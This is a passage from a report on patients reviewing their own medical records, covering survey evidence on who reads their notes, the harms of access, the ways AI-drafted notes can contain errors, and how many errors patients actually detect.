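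The 52% probably overestimates the share of notes people read. Someone who had six appointments and opened one note counts as a reader. Only 27% of the people approached completed the survey, and weighting may not fully correct for that. People also confuse notes with test results and other parts of the portal. To address this, Walker (2019), in *OpenNotes After 7 Years*, showed patients a screenshot of where the notes were and checked their answers against portal logs. The federal survey had no logs to check against.

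Walker's survey is the largest of people who read their notes. In 2017 her team invited 136,815 portal users at health systems in Boston, Seattle and rural Pennsylvania, and 22% responded. After exclusions, the analysis covered 22,947 readers and 763 non-readers. The team invited about four times as many known readers as non-readers, and few non-readers replied, so these numbers do not show that nearly everybody reads their notes. Three-quarters of the readers had been reading notes for at least a year, and half had read at least four.

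Of the 763 non-readers, about half had forgotten about the notes or did not know they were available. Another 10% did not know they had a right to look, 9% were too busy, 7% did not think reading would be useful, and 6% could not find the notes. Some said they trusted their clinicians. An invitation could reach people who forgot or did not know, but it would do little for those who don't look because they trust their clinicians.

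In Finland, the national portal, My Kanta, collects records from public and private providers in one place. *Patients' Experiences of Web-Based Access to Electronic Health Records in Finland* (Kujala, Hörhammer and colleagues, 2022) reports that 92% of adults aged 18 to 65 used the portal in 2021. It is also the only way to renew a prescription electronically, which brings in people who might not otherwise use it. In the paper's own survey of people logging out of My Kanta, viewing notes was still the most common reason for the visit, at 31%, ahead of test results at 22%.

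That survey had a response rate of 0.7%, so it is weak evidence about the typical Finn. But it shows that some patients check their notes without being asked. Of the 2,178 people who answered an open question about the benefits of reading their notes, 234 mentioned being able to check them, mostly to find errors and misunderstandings or to ask for corrections.

Americans have to look in more places for their records. In Richwine's survey, 59% had more than one portal, and only 7% used an app that combines them. A patient may read the family doctor's note and never see the specialist's letter that repeats or contradicts part of it.

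### Who is missing

People who get more medical care are more likely to look at their records. Richwine reports that 69% of adults with a chronic condition and 76% of those with a recent cancer diagnosis used their online records, compared with 65% of all adults. This helps subject review, because these people have longer records and more to lose from a mistake.

The figures on education are less encouraging. Nearly two-thirds of Walker's respondents had finished college. About 5% of respondents in Boston and Seattle, and 26% in rural Pennsylvania, had no more than a high-school education. Among respondents, readers and non-readers had similar backgrounds. But fewer than half of outpatients at each site had a portal account, so the survey left out most patients, and the larger differences may be between those with an account and those without.

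A more recent poll by the health-research organisation KFF, from September 2025, found that most Americans in every income, education and racial group had used a health app or website in the past year. That is a good sign, but usage could still differ widely between groups, for example 55% in one and 90% in another. The poll also counted people who used an app or website only to book an appointment.

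The groups least represented among readers often got the most from reading. In Walker's survey, 65% of readers with a high-school education or less rated notes as very important for preparing for visits, compared with 46% of those with a master's degree or doctorate. So did 68% of readers who usually spoke a language other than English at home, compared with 50% of English speakers, but the first group made up only about 2% of the readers who answered. A clinic that wants help from patients who relied on an interpreter would have to translate the note or go through it with them.

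The effect of age on who reads is harder to judge. The 92% figure for Finland leaves out people over 65, who have the most medical notes. Many older people do read their notes, since half of the people in the Finnish survey were over 65, but the survey missed those who never log in because the invitation appeared only at logout.

These portal figures all leave out people without internet access or the confidence to use it. For them, a clinic could print a signed note before the patient leaves, and a social worker could read last month's case note aloud at the next home visit. Both take staff time, which is an argument for doing them only where an error in the record could do serious harm.

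### Relatives and carers

Relatives already read some records. Richwine found that the share of carers who opened the online record of the person they look after rose from 24% in 2020 to 51% in 2024. In Walker's survey, 38% of readers had shared or discussed a note with a relative or someone else.

A daughter who sat in on her father's appointment can check the note against her own memory of it. She may know his medicines better than he does, and she can read the note if he cannot because of dementia, poor eyesight or a language barrier. If she was not in the room, she is still a good judge of the biographical facts, but not of what her father told the doctor.

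Record holders should give relatives their own login, with the patient's agreement. Otherwise relatives use the patient's account, and staff cannot tell who reported an error. This already happens. Walker's team sent invitations to patients' own accounts and email addresses, and 874 of the 29,656 replies came from care partners. A separate login also lets a patient keep some notes private from a relative, such as notes about that relative.

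### On request or automatically

Giving people their records only on request takes few resources, and it avoids sending sensitive text to people who do not want it or to an inbox that others can open. But people mostly ask when they already suspect something, as the London patient did.

Automatic release covers everybody else. Finland and Sweden post notes to national portals, and family doctors in England have had to show patients new entries online by default since the end of October 2023. Patients still have to log in to read the notes, so inviting them to do so matters as much as giving them access.

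The best evidence on whether invitations get patients to read their records comes from the American open-notes trial. In the first year, patients in Boston and at Geisinger, a rural Pennsylvania health system, received an email whenever a doctor signed a note. Geisinger then stopped sending the emails, while Boston continued. John Mafi and colleagues reported in 2016 that Boston patients kept viewing notes about as often as before. Geisinger patients viewed far fewer once the emails stopped, and their reading had not recovered by the end of the second year. The comparison was not randomized, but the timing makes the end of the emails the most likely cause of the drop.

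A clinician's encouragement may also help. Among Americans in Richwine's survey who had been offered access, 87% of those whose provider had encouraged them used their portal, and 82% of these users viewed notes. Without encouragement, 57% used their portal, and 57% of these users viewed notes. Together, these rates mean that about 71% of those who were encouraged viewed a note, compared with 32% of those who were not.

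Some of this gap must come from clinicians encouraging patients who come often or already seem keen. Since 89% of people with an offer said somebody had encouraged them, encouraging the rest would raise the share who view notes only from 67% to 71%, even if encouragement caused the whole gap. Clinicians have more room to improve what they ask for. In Walker's survey, only a third of readers said a clinician had encouraged them to read notes specifically, and asking a patient to check a note for mistakes is more specific still.

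### The whole record or a short list

A record holder could send the subject the full record or a few facts to confirm. Ruth Hadley, the invented school cook, might get a message with four lines: you smoke; you have had a chest X-ray; you are retired; you have had a cough for six weeks. She could correct three of them in a minute on her phone, without first having to decipher "crackles at right lung base". Of the 1,175 people in the Finnish survey who described a problem with reading notes, 523 mentioned medical terms. In the United States, 57% of portal users now look at their records through an app.

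Replying would be easier too. At least 12% of American patients now message their providers through portals, according to HealthDay's *Patient portal messages double, doctors face rising workload* (2026). Tapping "this is wrong" beside a line takes less effort than writing a message.

But a list contains only what the record contains, so Hadley's list would not mention her weight loss, and after confirming everything else she might reasonably think the note was complete. Writing the list can also introduce mistakes, particularly if an AI system does it. And other clinicians will act on the whole record, which the subject usually has a right to see anyway.

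It is probably best to send both the list and the full note, starting with the list, then an open question such as "Did you tell us anything important that is missing here?", then the note. The software should copy the list items from the note word for word where it can, so that a subject who confirms an item is confirming what the record contains.

### At once or later

Speed matters mainly because patients soon forget what was said. Early reports also arrive while the recording still exists and before other staff have acted on the error. The Finnish respondents complained that notes took days or weeks to appear, and some visits never appeared at all.

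One reason to wait is to give the clinician time to correct and sign the draft. Another, covered in the next section, is that bad news may reach someone before a person can explain it. Immediate release is already common for test results. HealthDay's *More than 2 in 3 patients view test results before their doctor* reports that 68.6% of respondents in the 2024 federal survey had seen results before hearing from their clinician.

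For an ordinary consultation, the note should go out as soon as the clinician signs it. A reminder just before the next appointment would also be worth sending. Half of the readers in Walker's survey said notes were very important for preparing for visits, and patients can raise a mistake at the appointment with someone who can change the record. They will have forgotten some of the conversation by then, so the reminder should not replace the first message.

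### With or without a label

People who know that software drafted a note can look for the errors that software tends to make, such as describing an examination that never happened. They can also ask whether a recording exists. Without a label saying so, Hadley might assume that the doctor had confused her with another patient, or doubt her own memory.

However, people soon skip a label that appears on every note. The label may also make them distrust accurate notes and send in mistaken reports. Readers learn little from a bare statement that AI helped write a note, because the same words would fit a draft the doctor rewrote and one the doctor signed unread. Consent to recording at the start of a visit can't replace a label either. Annie, the tool that generated the London patient's false diabetes diagnosis, worked from a hospital document, so there was no conversation at which anyone could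 have asked him.

A useful label would name the tool and the person who signed the record, and give the date the recording will be deleted. To test whether the label helps people find more errors, researchers could plant errors in records and show the label to only half of the readers. Until somebody does this, the main argument for labels is that people have an interest in knowing how an organisation produced a record about them.

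## Harms of showing people their records

Urging people to read their records closely and promptly will harm some of them. A reader may learn of an illness from their phone, find an insulting description, or discover that the doctor misunderstood them. A violent partner may read the record too. Clinicians who expect patients to read their notes may leave things out, which makes the record worse for everybody. Most of the evidence comes from health services that opened their notes before AI scribes were common, so it mainly shows how people react to notes written by clinicians, not AI.

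### Bad news before an explanation

*Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results* (Suresh, Steitz and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and largest of several surveys of how American patients feel about the immediate release of test results. It covered 13,898 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee whose records confirmed that they had recently viewed results. While waiting, 28% had felt at least somewhat worried. After seeing their results, 4.6% felt more worried than before, and most felt less worried or no different. The odds of feeling more worried were 55% higher among patients whose tests could diagnose cancer, but abnormal results in general made no clear difference.

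That last finding conflicts with *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results* (Steitz, Turer and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 8,139 patients and carers at four American medical centres. Among people who described their result as not normal, 16.5% felt more worried after seeing it, compared with 5.0% of those with normal results. The conflict may be due to how the two teams identified abnormal results. Suresh and colleagues used the record, which showed at least one abnormal result for two-thirds of their patients, while Steitz and colleagues asked the patients. Frightened patients are probably more likely to call a result abnormal.

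Even so, 95.7% of patients in the four-centre survey wanted their results at once, and the figure was almost the same among those whose results were not normal. Of the Vanderbilt patients who became more worried, 79.5% still planned to look immediately next time. Patients don't always understand what they see, however. *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026) found that 66% of Americans who saw results before hearing from a clinician thought they understood them well.

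A consultation note should shock patients less often, since they were at the consultation. But it may include a suspicion that the doctor did not mention, and an AI-written summary of a hospital letter may contain a diagnosis that nobody has discussed with the patient.

### Offence at the wording

In early 2022 a research project put the same questionnaire on the national patient portals of Estonia, Finland, Norway and Sweden. One question was whether users had ever felt offended by something in their record. *Users' Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records* (Wang, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) analysed the answers of 9,094 Norwegians, and *Understanding Patient-Reported Offenses in Electronic Health Records* (Simola, Kujala and colleagues, 2026) analysed those of 4,590 Finns.

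| Country | Group | Share who had ever felt offended |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | All mental-health patients | 36.3% |
| Norway | Mental-health patients treated as hospital inpatients | 58.5% |
| Norway | Other patients | 11.7% |
| Finland | Mental-health patients | 25.4% |
| Finland | Cancer patients | 9.9% |
| Finland | Patients with other conditions | 11.6% |

*Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records* (Fagerlund, Bärkås and colleagues, 2024) pooled data from 6,157 mental-health patients in all four countries and found that 34.8% had felt offended. The sample includes the Norwegians and Finns, so this is not independent confirmation. In Walker's survey of American note readers, about one in ten had felt judged or offended. These figures count people who have ever taken offence, and the share of individual notes that offend somebody is probably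 much lower.

Simola and colleagues studied the explanations of 502 Finns who had been offended by their health records. The most common reason was an error (25%), followed by disrespectful writing (17%) and unnecessary information (12%). One mental-health patient saw a doctor about a foot problem and found recurrent depression listed first in the record. Having people review their own records could therefore remove some causes of offence, but an accurate record can still offend, for example with a blunt remark about weight.

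Clinicians see less of this harm. Petersson and Erlingsdóttir (2018), in *Open Notes in Swedish Psychiatric Care (Part 2)*, surveyed staff a year and a half after the Skåne region opened its psychiatric notes to patients, and 699 of 2,521 replied. Of those who answered the question about offence, 54% knew of no offended patient, 39% knew of one to three, and 6% of more. But staff know only about the patients who tell them. Four in ten respondents said no patient had ever talked about reading the notes, and about half of the Norwegians who found a mistake or omission did nothing about it.

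### Lost trust

Finding a mistake can damage a patient's relationship with the person who wrote it, even when subject review works as intended. *Patient Experiences With Full Electronic Access to Health Records and Clinical Notes* quotes an American veteran who found the word "hostile" in a note from an optometry visit and said, "I felt there was a wall there after that." Another veteran found a note that was completely wrong and told the doctor, who corrected it.

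How staff respond to a patient's objection probably matters as much as the mistake itself. A Finnish cancer patient objected to a nurse's remark about how much the patient had cried, and the chief doctor had it removed. A Norwegian patient asked a therapist to remove a description of the patient as disinterested and absent, and never got a reply.

Access seems to build trust on average. In Norway, 69% of mental-health patients agreed that reading their records had increased their trust in health professionals, compared with 60% of other patients, although the mental-health patients also reported more mistakes and more offence. *Open Notes in Mental Health*, a review of the research, reports that trust grew when patients found the notes accurate and respectful, and fell when they found errors, omissions or judgmental language. Some loss of trust is deserved, and it is useful for a patient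 to learn that a clinician signs drafts without reading them.

### Unwanted readers and other people's secrets

In the four-country survey, 3.1% of mental-health patients said that relatives or others had demanded access to their records, and 10.7% said that unauthorised people had seen their health information. *A Nordic Perspective on Patient Online Record Access* reports that 4% of all Swedish respondents (501 of 12,334) said someone had seen their record without consent. Some of the people who saw the records may have been hospital staff with no reason to look, so the figures do not show how often partners or parents are responsible.

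Evidence about abusers getting into patients' records consists mostly of clinicians' fears and a few cases. *Patient Online Record Access in English Primary Care* quotes a GP about a patient who had disclosed domestic violence and whose partner then got into the record where it was listed. Staff interviewed for *Primary care staff's views and experience of patients' online access* described coerced access as a potential risk, not something they had seen. Swedish psychiatric staff feared that patients would stop naming an abuser who could demand their password, according to *A Theoretical Twist on the Transparency of Open Notes*.

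Patients may be at risk even if an abuser sees only that a visit took place. One expert in *Preparing Patients and Clinicians for Open Notes in Mental Health* pointed out that a relative who sees a mental-health visit on the portal might suspect the patient of "gossiping". Subject review adds another risk, because a text message asking somebody to check the note from Tuesday's visit reveals the visit to anyone holding the phone. Staff should ask patients in private whether they want such messages and where to send them.

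Records also contain what other people said, such as a daughter telling the doctor that her father is drinking again, or a neighbour reporting a family to social services. To protect people like these, mental-health staff in Norway keep the details vague. In *Impact on patient-provider relationship and documentation practices*, one of them explains that the record should not state that a stepfather molested the patient, only that it happened "in the family". The next clinician then cannot tell from the record whether the stepfather still lives with other children.

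### Teenagers and parents

*Adolescent and parental proxy online record access* (Hagström, Hägglund and Blease, 2025) reports that Sweden, Norway and the UK normally give young people access at 16 and end parents' access when the child is between 11 and 13. Between those ages, families have to apply or discuss access with a clinician. So by default, nobody at home can check a 14-year-old's online record. Finland sets no minimum age, and professionals decide about parents' access case by case.

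Many American hospitals offer teenagers their own portal account and parents a separate one with a limited view. In *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians*, Ip, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested whether parents use the teenagers' accounts. They used software to search 3,429 accounts of patients aged 13 to 18 at three children's hospitals for messages that a parent had evidently written, such as those mentioning "my son". Doctors read a sample to measure the software's mistakes. After correcting for these, the team estimated that parents had used between 64% and 76% of the accounts, depending on the hospital. At most 10% of the teenagers had a registered parent account alongside their own.

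The study covered only accounts that had sent a message. Parents may be more likely than teenagers to send one, so the share across all accounts could be lower, but the method missed parents who read without writing. Either way, a hospital cannot assume that only the teenager sees what it posts to a teenager's account, or that the teenager wrote an error report sent from that account.

Little is known about how reading their records affects teenagers. Hagström and colleagues found no study that had measured anxiety among adolescents or parents after they read a record. In a survey of 218 Swedish portal users aged 15 to 19, 7% said somebody had opened their record without consent. Parents seem to gain from access. In one American study, 91% of those who read their hospitalised child's record felt more in control.

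### Less candid notes

In the Swedish psychiatric survey, 22% of staff said they had become less candid since patients gained access. The figure was 38% among doctors and 62% among psychologists. Before the change, about 60% of each profession had worried that this would happen, which was about right for psychologists but too pessimistic for doctors. Hagström and colleagues cite a survey in which 72% of English GPs said they already wrote less candidly or would do so, a figure that mixes experience with prediction. By contrast, *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* reports that few clinicians with experience of open notes say they are "dumbing down" what they write.

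"Less candid" notes may be better or worse. A psychologist who stops calling patients manipulative has probably improved the notes, but one who leaves out a suspicion that a patient is hiding suicidal plans has created an omission that the patient is unlikely to report. These surveys did not distinguish between the two kinds of change, and they asked clinicians about their notes without examining the notes themselves.

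Some Norwegian mental-health professionals keep shadow records, which are private notes on paper or on their own computers, according to research that Fagerlund and colleagues cite. Patients cannot correct errors in these notes because they do not know the notes exist.

### Who answers the surveys

Only about 5% of the American note readers in Walker's survey felt more worried after reading, and about 3% were very confused. These figures are reassuring if respondents resemble non-respondents, but there is reason to doubt that they do. *Online Access to Doctors' Notes* (Vodicka, Mejilla and colleagues, 2013) compared patients' privacy concerns before and after the original open-notes trial. The share with concerns rose from 32.9% to 36.6%, and 99% wanted access to continue. But the analysis left out the patients whom reading was most likely to harm, namely those whose doctors had refused them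 access, those who withdrew and those whose accounts became inactive.

A survey on a portal also misses anyone who read something upsetting and never logged in again. Response rates were low, about one in five in the two studies of test results and 0.37% in Finland. If one in five Vanderbilt patients responded, and those who didn't were three times as likely to become more worried (13.8% instead of 4.6%), the overall share would be about 12%.

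Surveys can also overstate harm, because angry people have a reason to fill in a questionnaire about their records. This may have inflated the figures for offence in the Nordic surveys. Surveys are worst at detecting rare and severe harms. For example, somebody whose partner controls their portal account may not see the questions, and is unlikely to answer honestly if they do.

### What AI drafting changes

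The Nordic surveys contain no direct evidence about AI-written records, but 19 of the 502 offended Finns complained that a professional had written something they never discussed. Some offended American readers objected to notes of examinations that they said had not taken place. AI scribes make both kinds of mistake. Fabrications about drugs or suicidal thoughts can be especially harmful, because the subject may feel accused and a parent or partner who reads them may believe them. Such fabrications may also make subjects doubt their own memory. Patients who find a fabrication might blame the software or conclude that the doctor signed the note without reading it, and it would be useful to know which is more common.

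Software may also choose a blunt word that no clinician would, and the clinicians in Guo and colleagues' study seldom edited a draft's tone. But clinicians' own notes set a low standard. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* analysed 54,936 hospital admission notes and found language casting doubt on the patient's account in 71% of them, more often when the patient was Black. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a study that found stigmatising language in 43% to 59% of several types of hospital note, and tests language models for detecting it. A well-instructed AI scribe might write more politely than many doctors. Researchers could test this by showing patients an AI draft and a clinician's note of the same visit, unlabelled, and asking whether anything in either offends them.

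The bigger change may be in what gets into the record. A clinician who types a note decides what to leave out. *Juggling confidentiality and safety* reports that some English GPs do not record domestic violence if the patient asks them not to. An AI scribe drafts the note from everything said in the room, so the clinician has to notice a dangerous sentence and delete it. The same problem arises when a teenager talks to the doctor with a parent present and then alone, because the software may put both conversations into one note. Until somebody tests how well clinicians catch such sentences, it would be safer to switch off the recording for the private part and write that part by hand.

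### Safeguards and their costs

Delaying patients' access to a record gives the clinician time to telephone them first. *Patient and Health Care Provider Perspectives on Patient Access to Test Results* describes a cancer centre where as many as a third of oncologists thought patients should never see results before a consultation. But many people in *Factors Associated With Portal and Telehealth Uptake and Use*, a study in a low-income American community, found waiting more stressful than seeing even a bad result. A delay also makes errors in a consultation note harder to notice and check. In the United States, a blanket policy of delay probably counts as illegal information blocking, according to Richwine and colleagues. Some states nevertheless require short delays for particular results, as Texas does for those likely to show cancer.

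Hospitals can let patients choose when to see their results. In *Patients' choices regarding online access to laboratory, radiology and pathology test results* (Hulter, Langendoen and colleagues, 2023), patients at a Dutch hospital set this on the portal. According to the review *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, most Dutch portal users in one study chose a one-day delay for laboratory results, and some later shortened it. In the United States, only 28% of patients with recent tests recalled being offered a choice. Offering one mainly takes staff time, since someone has to explain the options before the test. Explaining the reason for the test is not a substitute, because it did not clearly reduce worry in the pooled results of Steitz and colleagues.

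**Hidden sections.** Swedish clinicians can put sensitive material in a template that does not appear online. Only 6.4% of the psychiatric staff in Skåne used it, and 35% said they checked for confidential material when they wrote a note. Hidden sections protect people only if staff remember to use them. Fabrications can also survive longest there, because these sections hold statements about abuse or danger that the subject never sees.

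**Separate access for teenagers.** Separate accounts for teenagers and parents protect confidential care, but only if staff set up both and explain the difference. Separate accounts can also stop parents from seeing errors they are well placed to catch, such as a wrong allergy. Some teenagers and caregivers in *Advice for Improving the Experience of Web-Based Patient Portals* suggested that the clinician and the teenager agree on what to leave out of the note. That would let parents check the rest.

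**Legal exceptions.** Swedish law lets a provider withhold part of a record if reading it would make the patient's condition seriously worse, or if disclosing it could endanger another person it mentions. American privacy rules let a provider refuse access that would probably endanger someone's life or physical safety, but not because of a general concern that the patient will be upset. They also protect the identity of anyone, other than a clinician, who gave information under a promise of confidentiality. In the EU, a person's right to a copy of their data must not adversely affect the rights of others.

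Norwegian lawyers have argued that decisions to restrict access must rest on the individual and not the diagnosis. Excluding whole groups of patients would be simpler, and the Skåne staff most often named personality disorders, psychosis and paranoia as conditions for which open notes might cause problems. But excluding psychiatric inpatients could mean losing many reports of mistakes. In Norway, they were the most likely to feel offended by their records and also the most likely to report mistakes. Of these inpatients, 68% said their record contained a mistake, compared with 27% of patients outside mental health care, though nobody checked how many of the mistakes were real. When a record holder does hide a passage, it should ask a second clinician to check the passage against the recording or other evidence, and set a date for reviewing the restriction.

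## How many errors people notice

A clinic that asks patients to check their notes wants to know the detection rate, the share of errors they will find. Most surveys instead measure the share of people who have ever noticed an error, and two clinics with different detection rates can get the same survey result. Suppose each clinic surveys 100 patients who have read one note, and 20 patients at each say they found an error. At the first clinic, every note contained one error, so the patients found 20% of the errors. At the second, only 20 notes contained one, and the patients found them all.

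The surveys are still useful, because they show which mistakes people notice, who notices them and roughly how many reports a clinic might receive.

### Surveys of people who have read their records

*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) uses the same 2017 survey of American patients as Walker. Of 22,889 people who had read at least one note in the past year, 21.1% said they had found something they thought was a mistake, not counting typing errors, and another 13.1% were not sure. Among those who reported a mistake, 42.3% called the worst one somewhat or very serious, which is about 9% of all the readers.

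At two of the three health systems, people who had found a serious mistake could describe it. The researchers sorted 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes into categories, and some fitted more than one. Of these descriptions, 27.5% concerned diagnoses, 23.9% medical history, 14.0% medicines or allergies, and 8.4% tests or procedures. The physical examination accounted for 6.7%, including examinations that patients said had never happened, and conversations that patients said had never taken place also accounted for 6.7%. In 6.5% of cases, the notes were about somebody else.

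One patient read in a pathology summary that cancer had reached two lymph nodes, then saw that the detailed report listed three. The doctor had read only the summary, and the treatment plan changed. A pianist who saw a doctor about pain in one hand found that the note recorded no such pain. Nobody checked these accounts against the records, so some may be misunderstandings. But Weiner's recordings also showed that doctors write down things that did not happen, so the complaints about recorded examinations that never took place are believable.

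Some groups of readers were much more likely than others to say they had found a mistake:

| Groups compared | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| High-school education or less / master's degree or doctorate | 12.0% | 25.6% |
| Good or better health / fair or poor health | 19.9% | 27.7% |
| Work outside health care / work in health care | 19.4% | 30.9% |
| Speak a language other than English or Spanish at home / speak English | 11.4% | 21.5% |
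| Read one note in the past year / read four or more | 9.9% | 27.0% |

Sick people have longer records, so they probably have more errors to find. The gap by education is harder to explain this way, since doctors are unlikely to write more accurate notes about people with less education. Part of the gap may reflect where people live. Only 11.4% of readers at Geisinger, in rural Pennsylvania, had found a mistake, against 24% in Boston. But people with a high-school education were still much less likely than college graduates to report a serious mistake after the researchers adjusted for age, health, number of notes read and other differences. They most likely noticed fewer of the mistakes in their notes.

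The figures for health-care workers also suggest that readers miss mistakes. If the notes about these workers were about as accurate as everyone else's, other readers were only about 63% as likely to find a mistake (19.4 ÷ 30.9), and would have missed many even if the health-care workers had missed none. This estimate is rough, because health-care workers may read more notes or object to things that others would let pass.

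Patients who spoke another language at home were about half as likely as English speakers to find any mistake, which makes it harder to rely on patients to catch interpreters' mistakes.

The 9.9% for people who had read one note gives a very rough idea of the detection rate. If one note in five contained a mistake, these readers noticed about half of them. If one in two did, which is about the share with unsupported information in Weiner's clinics, they noticed about a fifth. The true figure could lie outside this range, because the survey counted notes read in the past year but asked about mistakes people had *ever* found, and because some of the reported mistakes may not have been real.

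Four out of five readers felt confident or very confident that they could find mistakes. Their confidence is weak evidence that they can, because readers who miss an error usually have no way to learn of it.

### Other surveys and what they asked

Two British surveys asked users of a portal that combines hospital and family-doctor records in north-west London about errors they had noticed. The 2017 survey, reported in *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* (Freise, Neves and colleagues, 2021), asked about errors noticed while using the portal that day. The survey in 2018 and 2019, reported in *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* (Lear, Freise and colleagues, 2022), asked about any errors users had noticed on it. Respondents to both surveys mentioned wrong addresses and appointments as well as clinical errors, such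 as a diagnosis of cancer in a patient who did not have it.

Healthwatch's *The extent and impact of inaccurate NHS patient records* (2025) reports a poll of adults in England, whether or not they used a patient portal. One person said their records listed two full hysterectomies and one partial one. Fagerlund and colleagues analysed the Nordic and Estonian survey of mental-health patients, which also asked about errors.

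| People surveyed | What the question covered | Share who had noticed an error |
|---|---|---|
| 22,889 American note readers, 2017 | Any visit note they had ever read | 21.1% |
| London portal users, 2017 (210 responses) | That day's use of the portal | 12.4% |
| 445 London portal users, 2018–19 | All their use of the portal | 17.8% |
| 1,800 adults in England, 2025 | All their medical records, including missing details | 23% |
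| 6,157 mental-health patients in four countries, 2022 | Their online record | 47.9% |

On the London portal, 12.4% of respondents found errors in one day's use and only 17.8% in all their use, a surprisingly small difference. A wrong address appears at every login, which may explain part of this, and people with something to complain about may have been keener to answer. The response rate in the second London survey was about 4%. Healthwatch's poll used a representative sample, so it is less prone to this self-selection, but it includes people who have never looked at their records.

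The overall figure for mental-health patients is high, but rates differed widely between countries. In Estonia, 21.3% had found an error, compared with 50.7% in Sweden. Nobody knows whether Swedish records are worse, whether Swedish patients read more of them, or whether the patients who answered differed in some other way.

Two of the surveys found opposite age patterns. Healthwatch found that 33% of people aged 18 to 24 had noticed an inaccuracy, compared with 17% of those over 65. In the American survey, the share was 11.2% for the youngest group and 22.8% for people aged 65 and over. The American figures cover only people who read their notes, and older readers have more notes to find mistakes in. In the general population, many older people may never have looked at their records. Healthwatch could not tell whether younger people's records contain more errors or younger people are more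 aware of them.

Many people report missing information when surveys ask about it. Among the mental-health patients, 35.5% had found an omission. Of the people in England who had noticed a problem, 29% said a diagnosed condition was missing and 29% said important medical history was missing, compared with 26% who mentioned wrong personal details and 16% who mentioned wrong details about medicines. Some of the missing items were probably in the full record, because the NHS App usually shows only a summary going back to November 2023. But people do notice at least large gaps, such as a missing diagnosis, when asked. A clinic should ask separately what is missing, because a patient may not think of an omission as a mistake.

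### Comparing patients with professional reviewers

To estimate how many errors patients miss, researchers can have someone else check the same records. Giardina, Vaghani and colleagues (2025) did this at Geisinger in *Charting Diagnostic Safety*. The study included 467 patients whom an algorithm had flagged for an unexpected return visit after seeing a primary care doctor. The patients read their notes and answered structured questions about whether anything had gone wrong with the diagnosis. Two clinicians reviewed the charts without knowing what the patients had said. The patients raised 51 concerns and the reviewers raised 31, with 11 in common.

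Ecologists use capture–recapture to estimate how many fish are in a pond. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is roughly the share of the whole pond they caught the first time. Here, the reviewers' 31 concerns are the marked fish and the patients' 51 are the second batch. Eleven concerns appear in both sets, so the estimated total is 51 × 31 ÷ 11 ≈ 144. By this estimate, the patients found 35% of all the concerns, the reviewers found 22%, and about 73 were found by neither.

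The capture-recapture method assumes that every error caught is real, that being in the first batch does not affect an error's chance of being in the second, and that the researchers can tell when the same error is in both. None of these assumptions holds well at Geisinger.

Some of the patients' concerns were probably false alarms. In I.M. Matters' *Bringing patients onto the diagnostic team* (2024), Hardeep Singh, one of the researchers, gives the example of a patient who hears "viral illness", later sees the virus's medical name in the record, and concludes that the doctor missed the diagnosis, when both descriptions are right. Patient Safety Learning's *Partnering with patients and families living with chronic conditions* (2023) summarises a study of an online form that patients filled in before a visit, in which researchers judged 63% of the diagnostic concerns to be probable problems.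 If roughly the same share applied at Geisinger, about 32 of the 51 concerns would be real, and the estimated total would fall from 144 to about 90. The reviewers' share would rise to 34%. The patients' share would stay at about 35%, because it depends only on how many of the reviewers' 31 concerns the patients also raised, which is 11.

The patients and the reviewers also looked for different things. The reviewers mostly found uninvestigated symptoms, tests that nobody had ordered and missing referrals to specialists, while the patients wrote about poor communication, inaccurate notes and doctors who did not take them seriously. If each group tends to catch what the other misses, the small overlap between their findings makes the estimated total too high, and each group found a larger share of the errors than the calculation suggests.

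Counting different concerns as the same one has the opposite effect, making the estimated total too low and the patients' share too high. Traber Giardina, who led the study, told I.M. Matters that even where patients and reviewers agreed that there was a concern, they did not identify the same issues. If only four of the 11 overlaps were really about the same issue, the estimated total would be 395 and the patients' share 13%. If none were, the formula would give no estimate.

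So the 35% could be too high or too low, and it concerns problems with diagnosis, not errors in the text of a note. The study is better evidence that patients add something to a professional review. If 63% of their concerns were real, they raised about 21 real ones that the reviewers had not, on top of the reviewers' 31. Reviewers were also more likely to have concerns about the charts of patients who agreed, when asked a single simple question, that they had been wrongly diagnosed.

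For AI scribe notes, researchers could avoid most of these assumptions by using the recording to list the errors and counting how many the patient reports.

### Planted errors in people's own answers

The planted-error tests most similar to subject review have shown people false statements about things they had said or done, mostly in surveys and psychology experiments.

One of the best of these studies used an accidental error in a yearly German household survey. Interviewers in the survey remind people of their previous answers to help them remember. *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding* (Eggs and Jäckle, 2015) describes a year when a data-processing mistake led interviewers to tell 393 people that they had been receiving a welfare benefit at the last interview, although those people had said then that the payments had ended. The interviewers then asked how long the benefit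 had continued.

Government payment records were available for 354 of these households. According to them, 74 had been receiving the benefit, so the reminder happened to be right. It was wrong for the other 280, and 100 of those people (35.7%) corrected it. The remaining 64.3% did not, and some of them gave an end date for a payment that had already stopped.

Six of the 74 people whose reminder was right objected to it. In all, 100 of the 106 objections were correct, a precision of 94%. Precision depends on the share of entries that are wrong, which here was nearly four in five. If people reacted the same way to 1,000 entries of which only 200 were wrong, they would raise about 71 correct objections and about 65 mistaken ones, and precision would fall to 52%. A clinic whose notes become more accurate should therefore expect a larger share of the reports it receives to be mistaken, even if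 its patients are as careful as before. The exact figures are uncertain because they rest on six mistaken objections from people who had already misreported the benefit once.

Whether people accepted the false reminder depended most on how hard it was to remember. Among people who had been on the benefit several separate times around then, 84% accepted it, compared with 60% of the others. Among those whose payments had ended one to three months before the previous interview, 80% accepted it, compared with 48% of those whose payments had ended 14 months or more before. Age, education and interest in the survey made no clear difference.

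This complicates the finding that sick people report more mistakes. Somebody who sees three specialists every month has many similar visits to tell apart, as did the people with several periods on the benefit. Such patients may report the most errors and still miss a larger share of the errors in their records than other people do.

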